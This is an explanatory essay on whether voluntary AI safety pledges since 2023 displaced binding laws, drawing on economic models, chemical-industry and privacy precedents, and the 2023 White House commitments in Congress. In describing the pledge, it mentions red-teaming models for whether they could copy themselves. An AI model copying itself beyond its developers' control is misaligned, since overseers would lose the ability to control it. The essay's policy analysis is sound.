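# Whether voluntary AI industry safety commitments displaced binding regulation

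## What it would mean for a voluntary commitment to displace a law

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a series of public promises about safety, including to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect them from theft. These are voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company about its own conduct that no law enforces. Binding regulation is a legal duty backed by an authority that can investigate, order or penalise. Over the same years, governments delayed, weakened or voted down most of the binding rules they had considered for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The European Union and a few American states did pass laws. Elsewhere, the safety rules for these models are still mostly the companies' own promises.

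Critics think the promises helped displace binding regulation by giving governments a reason to wait. This suspicion predates today's models. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 paper, repeats the scholar Ben Wagner's warning against "ethics washing", in which talk of ethics helps companies avoid regulation. Defenders reply that the promises filled a gap left by legislatures or laid the groundwork for law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later based formal rules on them.

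The White House took the defenders' view when seven companies signed a joint pledge in July 2023. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Outside observers were less sure. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether the pledge would contribute to regulation or block it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* said it might guide future rules "or perhaps forestall regulation".

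A voluntary commitment displaces a law when it causes a binding rule to be dropped, delayed or weakened. Displacement can therefore happen even when a law passes, if the commitment left it weaker than it would otherwise have been. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Defenders of voluntary commitments can read this as evidence that the commitments prepared the way for legislation, while critics can read it as evidence that companies limited how strict the law could be.

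### Three kinds of promise

Some commitments are joint pledges to a government. Officials and company executives negotiate the wording, and several companies sign at once, as they did in July 2023. Usually nobody is assigned to check whether the companies comply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public documents to score the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 pledge on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a lack of action, since the companies had not promised to publish most of the information the indicators required. This uncertainty is itself a result of having no monitor. A breach carries no legal penalty. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), enforcement under self-regulation depends on reputation, contract and pressure between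 the parties.

A company can also publish its own rules tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities, known as a responsible scaling policy or frontier safety framework. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had jointly pledged to each publish such a framework. AGORA has an archive copy of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and only has to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking.

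The company can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy in May 2025, and outside observers thought the changes weakened it. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose a consequence.

In the remaining arrangement, a government drafts a code and invites companies to sign. Canada did this for generative AI in 2023, and the G7 countries issued an international code. Because public officials write the code, they can include measures the companies would not have proposed, and the text can later serve as a draft for legislation. But signing is optional. Wang and colleagues list a company's options for any voluntary measure: stay out, implement part of it, or announce that it is taking part and change nothing.

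A statute differs on all three counts. A legislature writes it, and companies may lobby over the text but cannot decline to be covered. A public authority checks compliance. A company that breaches it can lose money or access to the market. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw its authorisation. Even an old statute has this force. Wildeford recalls the consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls.

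In practice, laws and voluntary commitments differ less sharply. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on companies assessing their own high-risk systems, and Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities the Act requires. Voluntary commitments can also gain some legal weight. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that spreads through voluntary commitments can become part of the standard of reasonable care. But a negligence suit normally requires that someone has already been harmed.

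### Four routes to displacement

Voluntary commitments can displace a law most directly by persuading legislators who would have supported it that the problem is under control. Stanford political economist Neil Malhotra described this strategy in an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019): firms try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with a problem themselves and that onerous rules are unnecessary. If this happened with AI, lawmakers who had backed a bill or been undecided should have moved away from it after the companies signed, and given the promises as a reason in private memos as well as in speeches. Lawmakers who dropped a bill because the companies seemed to be behaving well should also have responded when a company broke its word, since they then had grounds to support it again.

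Other politicians never wanted a law, and a commitment gives them an answer for voters who ask what the government is doing. Signs of this are that they opposed regulation before the companies made their promises, raise several other objections as well, and don't change their position when the promises fail. The commitment helps displace a law only if opposing the bill without it would have been so politically damaging that the politician would have given in. Otherwise, the vote would have been the same. Showing this effect requires evidence of real pressure, such as a close vote or strong public demand for the bill.

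Promises may also weaken the campaign for a law without changing any legislator's opinion. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voluntary environmental programmes with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Evidence of this route would lie largely outside parliament, in polls showing falling support for a bill or in advocacy groups that stop asking for a statute and start asking for better pledges. Lawmakers might never mention the commitments, but they would hear less from people who wanted a law. Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announced changes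 in corporate practice could raise public support for a law requiring the same thing, depending on people's political orientation.

Finally, voluntary commitments can delay a law when a government still intends to legislate but waits to see how the commitments work. In Egorov and Harstad's (2017) mathematical model of the interactions between regulators, activists and self-regulating firms, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A delay may do little harm if the law eventually passes, but often an election or a shift in public attention removes the chance to pass it. To test this explanation, one would look for a postponement that ministers tied to a trial of the commitments, perhaps with a review date, and check what happened when that date came. The explanation is much weaker if the timetable had begun to slip before the companies promised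 anything.

Climate researchers worry about a similar effect called mitigation deterrence, in which considering or expecting another climate measure reduces or delays cuts in emissions. For example, the prospect of removing carbon dioxide from the air later might weaken the incentive to burn less fossil fuel today (Carbon Brief, *Emissions should fall 'twice as fast' in case negative emissions fail*, 2021).

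### Citing a commitment and being moved by it

A minister who shelves a bill may cite the companies' promises as justification, but a speech cannot establish that the promises were a cause. They were a cause only if the bill would probably have fared better without them.

The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to police themselves, shows why it is hard to tell whether a voluntary commitment displaced a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the same document, called it only "a start". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the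 administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials who already hold that preference can be expected to cite an accord whether or not it changed anybody's mind.

A pledge also does not necessarily displace a law just because it comes first. When no law follows, the pledge may have been made because a law had no real chance of passing. The linguist Emily Bender suggested this to Tech Brew (2023), saying the White House might have sought promises because a split Congress had left it unable to do much to regulate. If so, pledges would be more common where laws were unlikely anyway, which would make them look more harmful than they were.

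The opposite distortion is just as possible. In Egorov and Harstad's model, firms facing an active regulator regulate themselves to head off public rules. Pledges would then be most common where laws were most likely. A simple count might show pledges and laws in the same countries, even if the pledges had delayed or weakened every one of those laws.

A company's motive for signing a commitment does not show whether the commitment displaced a law. A company can sign in the hope of avoiding a law and get the law anyway, or sign in good faith and still make a parliament less inclined to legislate. Displacement is also separate from whether the company keeps its promise. A promise that changes nothing inside the company can still stop a bill, which is the worst combination for the public. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose enough to show whether the commitments changed their behavior,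 but that would not show whether the commitments affected legislation.

### Four questions for every case

Comparing governments fairly means putting the same questions to each of them:

1. Was there a binding proposal with a real chance of becoming law?
2. Did the people who decided its fate cite the commitments?
3. Would the outcome probably have differed without the commitments?
4. Did lawmakers later codify the commitments, leave them in place as they were, or see them dropped?

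If no binding proposal was under serious consideration, voluntary commitments had little to displace, although they can in principle stop a bill before anyone drafts it. A government's announced legislative programme or a vote in one chamber is good evidence that a proposal was under serious consideration, while a speech calling for regulation is weak evidence. The public record most easily shows whether anyone cited the commitments as a reason not to legislate, but this is the least conclusive test of displacement. Even if nobody cited them, the commitments may have weakened the campaign for a law without leaving any quotations to show it.

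Whether a commitment displaced a law depends mostly on the third question, which nobody can answer by observation. The best available evidence is indirect: what the decision-makers had said before the companies signed, whether their other objections would have been enough to defeat the bill, and what happened to similar proposals where voluntary commitments played no part.

The last question, whether the commitments were later codified, tests the claim that voluntary promises lead to law. Codification turns what companies already promise or do into a legal duty. If it happens, it supports the defenders, though the commitments may still have limited what the law requires. The critics' claim that the commitments bought companies time looks stronger if they stay voluntary and the bill never returns. A company may also drop its promise with no law to replace it. Google said in 2018 that it would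 not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it formally removed that commitment in 2025.

A handful of cases cannot prove causation, even when each is examined with the same questions. Rost, who applied six questions to six AI oversight systems, says that a sample of that size can identify patterns but does not support causal inference. The governments that relied on pledges also differed in which party held power, how large their AI industry was and how much they feared losing it, and any of these could have prevented a law even without a pledge.

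## Evidence from other industries on self-regulation and later laws

AI companies began making safety pledges to governments only in 2023. American chemical manufacturers and websites made comparable promises in the 1980s and 1990s, so researchers have had time to study what followed. Economists have worked out when a promise should be enough to prevent a law, and experimenters have tested whether hearing about voluntary action makes people less supportive of compulsory measures.

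### When a law stops being worth the fight

Supporters of a new law have to organise, raise money and lobby, often against firms that already employ lobbyists. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) showed how firms can take advantage of this burden. In their model, firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to lobby for a law. If consumers do, the two sides fight over how strict it will be. Firms that anticipate this can restrain themselves just enough that the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the money and effort needed to win it.

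The idea that firms regulate themselves to prevent binding laws comes from the study of how established firms keep competitors out of a market. Firms normally do this by making entry unprofitable. With self-regulation, they treat the public better so that people have less reason to seek regulation.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and cost 30 to win, for a net gain of 70. The firms then promise voluntary measures worth 75. A law would now add only 25, less than the 30 it costs, so nobody who believes the promise campaigns for one. If the firms keep their promise, the public gets 75 instead of 70. If they keep only half of it, the public gets 37.5, which is 32.5 less than the law would have brought.

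| Illustration | Benefit to the public | Cost of campaigning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Promise kept in full | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Promise half kept | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

In this example, the public would have gained 70 from the law after subtracting the cost of winning it, so any promise worth more than 70 ends the campaign. The same rule holds for other figures, because a promise ends the campaign only when it is worth more than the law minus that cost. A promise that firms keep in full therefore does not leave the public worse off, even though it has displaced a law. Maxwell and colleagues likewise identify conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides once they count the costs of political influence.

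However, firms that do just enough to avoid a law would promise barely more than 70, so almost any shortfall would leave the public worse off than the law would have. Even if they promise 75, they have to deliver about 93% of it to match the law.

How long the loss lasts depends on whether campaigners notice that the promise is only half kept. If they do, they will see that a law would add 62.5, which makes a campaign costing 30 worth restarting. If nobody checks, as with most AI pledges, they may not find out. The cost of a campaign can also rise in the meantime, for instance because sympathetic legislators have lost their seats. Nobody would restart a campaign that cost 65, even if everyone knew about the broken promise.

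The example favors the law because it assumes perfect enforcement. If regulators delivered only half of the strict law's benefit, the public's net gain would be 20, less than under the half-kept promise. A fair comparison therefore requires estimating how well each would work in practice.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on American releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, since well-organised environmentalists can win a law more easily. Higher membership led firms to reduce their releases. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves when they face the threat of a law, but it doesn't show whether the reductions prevented any law. Environmental groups can also threaten a company's sales. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that firms with no active regulator still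 regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Signing a pledge is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that an AI company feared legislation.

### Whether voluntary action lowers support for a law

The theory also requires voluntary action to reduce demand for a law. Malhotra and colleagues found that it did when they told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The three groups play different parts in getting a law passed: voters can reward or punish politicians, activists bear much of the burden of a campaign, and officials help decide what happens. The researchers reached activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, and their study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel. Activists reacted like the other two groups. This result matters most for the economic model, in which a campaign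 stops because the people who would have run it no longer think it worthwhile.

But these experiments measured attitudes. In a real dispute, campaigners would tell voters and officials what the companies' programme left out, and support for a law might recover. Malhotra and colleagues also conclude that the strategy has limits. Since the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, one prominent holdout should weaken it. By the same reasoning, an AI pledge should reduce demand for a law less if a leading developer refuses to sign it.

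Other experiments suggest that people can become less supportive of a policy after thinking about their own efforts. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) used the campaign to study support for a higher carbon tax. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people, half of whom ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either read a description of the campaign without a checklist or were told nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. People who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), and the drop did not depend on their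 political ideology.

To find out why, Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action, while a checklist with a single, very easy step had no effect. This fits his explanation that people oppose further measures when they feel they have done enough. The explanation fits less well with his finding that people who only ticked a box saying that recycling was important became 15% less likely to support the tax. Stanford News notes that this effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether the drop in support came from people feeling morally good about themselves, but the result was unclear.

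Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether offering a mild policy reduces support for a stronger one. In the first, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and 70% accepted it. The others could also adopt a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Although this group could adopt both measures, only 55% accepted the tax. A repeat with more people found a smaller difference, 72% against 63%, which was just short of statistical significance.

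The nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. In an experiment that stressed how much the tax would raise prices, support fell from 45% to 26% when participants also had the option of a green electricity nudge. With a retirement savings nudge instead, support was nearly unchanged at 44%. Policy training did little to prevent this effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, 76% backed the tax if they considered it first, compared with 59% if they considered the nudge first. Just over half of these graduates had worked in roles that influenced policy.

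Among people who considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax, but 72% did so if the researchers had also told them how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. A government that wants both a pledge and a law may therefore be able to keep support for the law by being frank about the pledge's limits. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting individual actions as steps towards a larger goal. The White House did something like this in 2023 when it called the companies' promises a first step, which told people that a law should follow but not what the promises left undone.

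Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that, among 1,846 surveyed owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, information about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. By contrast, *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry.

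A carbon tax raises most people's bills, while the direct costs of a frontier AI safety law fall on a few large companies. Voters therefore have less reason to use a pledge as an excuse for avoiding such a law, unless opponents persuade them that the law would cost jobs or slow useful products. AI pledges may reduce public support for legislation less easily than the carbon tax experiments suggest. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments are the closer comparison because they concern promises by companies as an alternative to rules for companies.

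### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American manufacturers' trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged in industries that citizens and governments saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

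King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether the programme made its members cleaner and found that members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that the study covered 1,500 companies and allowed for differences in plant size and type of product (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, defended the programme's goals. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

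*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three weaknesses that help to explain the result. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a reassuring label, so they may be especially keen to join. Members can reduce their efforts because outsiders judge them by the label. Companies that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation recovers, so they have little reason to share the cost. The first two weaknesses are a particular problem for anyone using membership as a sign of safety.

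The programme improved. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with helping the programme achieve its promise. The trade association later required members to obtain independent certification. In King's account, successful programmes rely first on outside pressure, from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, to keep members in line, and also on impartial evaluators, often third parties, to check compliance. If an industry's promises succeed in removing the threat of a law, its members therefore lose one of their main reasons for keeping them.

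The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is much better evidence about whether companies break voluntary commitments than about whether those commitments displace laws. In 1986, Congress had already responded to the Bhopal disaster with a law requiring plants to report their toxic releases to the public. In 1990, the year after the programme began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and added duties to prevent chemical accidents. The industry's codes did not stop these amendments, though the amendments might have been stricter without them. The 1986 law also gave researchers data to judge the voluntary programme. Few comparable records exist for AI companies.

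### Online privacy in the United States

American privacy law comes closer to a case of displacement. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress that commercial websites were doing too little to protect visitors' personal information. It asked for a law covering children, and Congress passed one within months. For adults, the FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself. In July 1999, when many more sites were posting privacy policies, it advised Congress that legislation was not yet appropriate.

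In May 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reversed its position and voted three to two to ask Congress for an online privacy law. It had set out four basic standards, under which sites should tell people what data they collect, offer a choice about how it is used, let people see their own data and keep it secure. In a random sample of sites that collected personal information, only about a fifth met all four standards at least in part.

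George W. Bush won the presidency in November 2000 and appointed Timothy Muris chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2001. That October, Muris said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable online privacy law, and he promised stricter enforcement of existing laws instead. Congress passed no general online privacy law in the following two decades.

The commission's 1999 advice plainly rested on self-regulation, and there is good reason to think this was more than a pretext. When its own survey showed that self-regulation was falling short, a majority of commissioners asked for a law. An agency that only wanted an excuse to do nothing could have cited the growing number of privacy policies and waited another year.

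It is much less clear that the delay prevented a law. Had the commission asked for one in 1999, Congress would have had about a year and a half to act before the administration changed, instead of about eight months. But Republicans controlled both chambers throughout, and two of the five commissioners opposed legislation even after the disappointing survey. The reversal in 2001 probably owed more to the change of chairman than to any improvement by the websites. At most, the record supports the claim that self-regulation postponed the request for a law until there was little time left to pass it. The children's law makes the argument somewhat stronger, since it shows that a Republican Congress had been willing to legislate on online privacy when the commission asked, although protecting children was an easier cause to win.

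### The argument for commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that penalizing all risky development can cause harm, and that voluntary commitments may work better. They base this on a mathematical model of AI developers racing for a large prize.

At each step of the race, a developer can take safety precautions or skip them. Precautions cost money and slow it down. A developer that skips them moves faster but runs a risk of disaster, in which case it loses everything it has gained. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy pays best. In the main examples, a developer without precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, which divides the possibilities into three zones:

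- If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, skipping precautions pays better for the developers as a group as well as individually.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but competition leads them to skip precautions.
- Above about 78%, careful development wins without any intervention.

Two developers who both race at 1.5 times normal speed collect the prize at 1.5 times the normal rate, but only if they avoid disaster. Racing leaves them better off when 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is greater than 1, so the chance of disaster must be below one third, which is the lower boundary. For any speed *s*, the lower boundary is 1 − 1/*s* and the upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3*s*).

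Only the middle zone needs intervention. A regulator that punishes all risky development helps there, but also suppresses such development in the low-risk zone, where it is beneficial in the model. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, but nobody knows it early in a technology's life. By the time the risks are clear, the technology may be too established to control.

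Han and colleagues therefore let two developers choose, before they race, whether to agree to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept it. If one breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. A developer that never agreed can take risks without penalty. In the middle zone, the most useful strategy is to take precautions with a partner that has also committed, punish it if it cheats, and skip precautions if there is no agreement. In the simulations, this arrangement reduced risky development in the middle zone when punishment was relatively inefficient, without reducing it in the low-risk zone. Both kinds of enforcement gave similar results.

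This is a serious argument against assuming that a displaced law was a good one. A badly designed rule can do more harm than good, and a regulator acting early will often misjudge the risk. However, the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings but harms nobody else, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. Governments consider safety laws for frontier AI models largely because an accident or misuse could hurt people outside the company. Counting that harm would shrink the range of cases where skipping precautions is socially desirable.

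The model also has no legislature, so a commitment in it cannot displace a law. Its commitments work because developers who break them can be punished. Han and colleagues found that developers who sign and then cheat can persist when punishment is inefficient, and they stress the need for an effective way to punish violations. The pledges that AI companies have made to governments carry no sanctions, so a company can sign, skip the precautions and continue at full speed. A statute that let companies decide whether to make a safety commitment, but penalised them for breaking it, would be binding regulation and would be closer to what the model supports.

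## The 2023 White House commitments and the US Congress

On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met President Biden at the White House and agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The administration presented the commitments as a stopgap while Congress worked on a law. Eighteen months later, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models, which makes the commitments an obvious case for testing whether voluntary pledges displaced binding regulation.

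### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would cover, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether it could copy itself. The companies would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which a thief would need to run it. The other four commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on major new models, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

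The commitments gave the companies a lot of leeway. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies did not have to explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies could also publish a model's weights as long as they had considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called this a "gaping hole" because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version appeared online within a day. Emily Bender told Tech Brew that the commitments' vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to accept.

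Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September text, changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one. Under the July wording, a company well behind the frontier could have signed and never released a model that the promises covered. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

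Both versions state that the companies intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The signers thus agreed to describe their promises as temporary and regulation as the expected replacement, which a company trying to persuade Congress that no law was needed would have been very unlikely to do.

However, the clause placed little burden on the signers. It did not oblige them to support any bill, and it set no date for regulation. If Congress did nothing, the promises would continue and no company would have broken its word. The clause also did not specify which regulations would count or how strict they had to be, so a weak law could have released the companies from a stronger promise. It is much better evidence of what the signers were prepared to say about regulation in public than of what they wanted from Congress.

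Some of the companies went further than the clause. On the day of the pledge, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate hearing that "private action is not enough" and that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

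### How officials and lawmakers used the pledge

In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would require new laws, regulations and oversight. He promised to work with both parties on legislation. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

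Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* noted at the time that the promises fell well short of several bills already before Congress and "could be used as a rationale to slow-walk harder-edged legislation". Officials could not say when anyone would check the companies' progress, and one told reporters that legislation was still needed.

Three days later, Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) argued that earlier bills on online privacy, digital political advertising and content moderation had died after technology companies promised to regulate themselves. Senator Amy Klobuchar had fought for one of them, the Honest Ads Act, before social media platforms introduced their own transparency measures. But the article also blamed the failure of social media bills on party disputes, heavy lobbying and congressional leaders' lack of interest, so this history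 does not show how much the promises mattered.

Lawmakers who commented on the AI pledge mostly used it to argue for a law. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, praised the pledge in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments* and said that dealing with AI effectively "requires legislation to build and expand" on it. Klobuchar and her fellow Democrats Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal also welcomed the president's efforts and called for legislation. Warner (2023) wrote in *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* that "we need more than industry commitments".

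Warner then asked Biden to extend the July pledge to a wider range of AI products, and in August he wrote to the signers to request further voluntary commitments. In the same letters, he wrote that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress", according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments* (2023). He seems to have pursued voluntary commitments and regulation all along. He had written to AI companies in April, before the pledge existed, to ask them to adopt a series of best practices, and he went on calling for regulation. His requests for better pledges therefore may not mean that the July one had weakened his push for a statute.

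The argument that Axios feared did appear, though from a think tank. Castro and Omaar (2023), in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US*, argued that governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. They wanted the administration to encourage its allies, especially the European Union, to follow this example and avoid "heavy-handed regulations". They preferred voluntary measures for governing a technology that was changing quickly, and their case did not depend on the companies having solved the problem.

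### From Schumer's framework to the repeal of the executive order

Schumer had started work on AI legislation before the companies made their commitments. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* announced that he was circulating an outline of a "new regulatory regime". Axios (2023) reported that on 21 June 2023 he presented a legislative framework and said he would hold a series of "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn with developers, executives and other experts. Committee chairs would then propose the bills. Schumer decided to spend the autumn on forums a month before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused that part of the delay.

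Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology, moved faster and held a hearing on 25 July, four days after the pledge. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He then used them to argue for legislation, saying the companies' willingness to sign showed that the goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Here the commitments supported the case for binding regulation instead of displacing it, because a company that has publicly agreed to test its models will find it harder to claim that a law requiring tests is impossible to obey. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked the senators to go beyond the voluntary steps and force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

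By the subcommittee's next hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for a law. Companies developing high-risk AI would need a licence, and an independent body would oversee them. Developers would be liable for harm such as violations of privacy or civil rights, and would have to disclose the limits of their models. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

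The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025) records repeated references to the pledge that day. Smith supported licences for advanced models and an independent agency, and described the July commitments as the beginnings of the safety controls that should go with them. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, announced his company's endorsement of the pledge. He was more guarded about new rules, saying that existing laws already covered many uses of AI and that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing "when necessary". Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the senators against "half measures", including ethical principles that companies adopt in place of laws.

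Blumenthal also answered colleagues who opposed new rules. He said they believed existing laws already protected the public, and he did not mention anyone who thought the companies' promises were enough. He was trying to win votes for a licensing law and apparently considered the argument about existing laws more important to rebut.

The first binding federal rules came from President Biden, who signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models would have to tell the government when they were training one, how they protected its weights and what their red-teaming had found. According to JD Supra, the Commerce Department had until 29 January 2024 to put the reporting requirements in place. They applied mainly to models trained with more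 than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that probably no existing model had reached.

The order turned part of the pledge into a legal duty. In July the companies had promised to test new models and share information about risks, and the order required the largest developers to give the government their test results. But it did not create a licensing system or give the government a general power to keep an unsafe model off the market. Schumer acknowledged the limits of executive orders in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* and said it was now up to Congress to "augment, expand, and cement" this one with legislation.

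In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research, left most of the rule-making to the Senate's committees, and did not propose a licensing regime. Schumer then met the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, as he reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved several bills, which he welcomed in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*. None of those that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers became law.

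By the autumn of 2024, people were drawing opposite lessons from the pledge. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*, reported that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had praised the companies for publishing test results with their major new systems, as promised. That September, former insiders told Blumenthal's subcommittee not to rely on such promises. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, said she had learned "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". Buchanan did not suggest that the companies' conduct made legislation unnecessary, though satisfaction like his could lead an administration to stop pressing for a law.

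Donald Trump repealed the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their campaign platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. Wang and colleagues note that the government did not cancel the voluntary commitments. The commitments therefore outlasted the only binding federal rules that had developed from them.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

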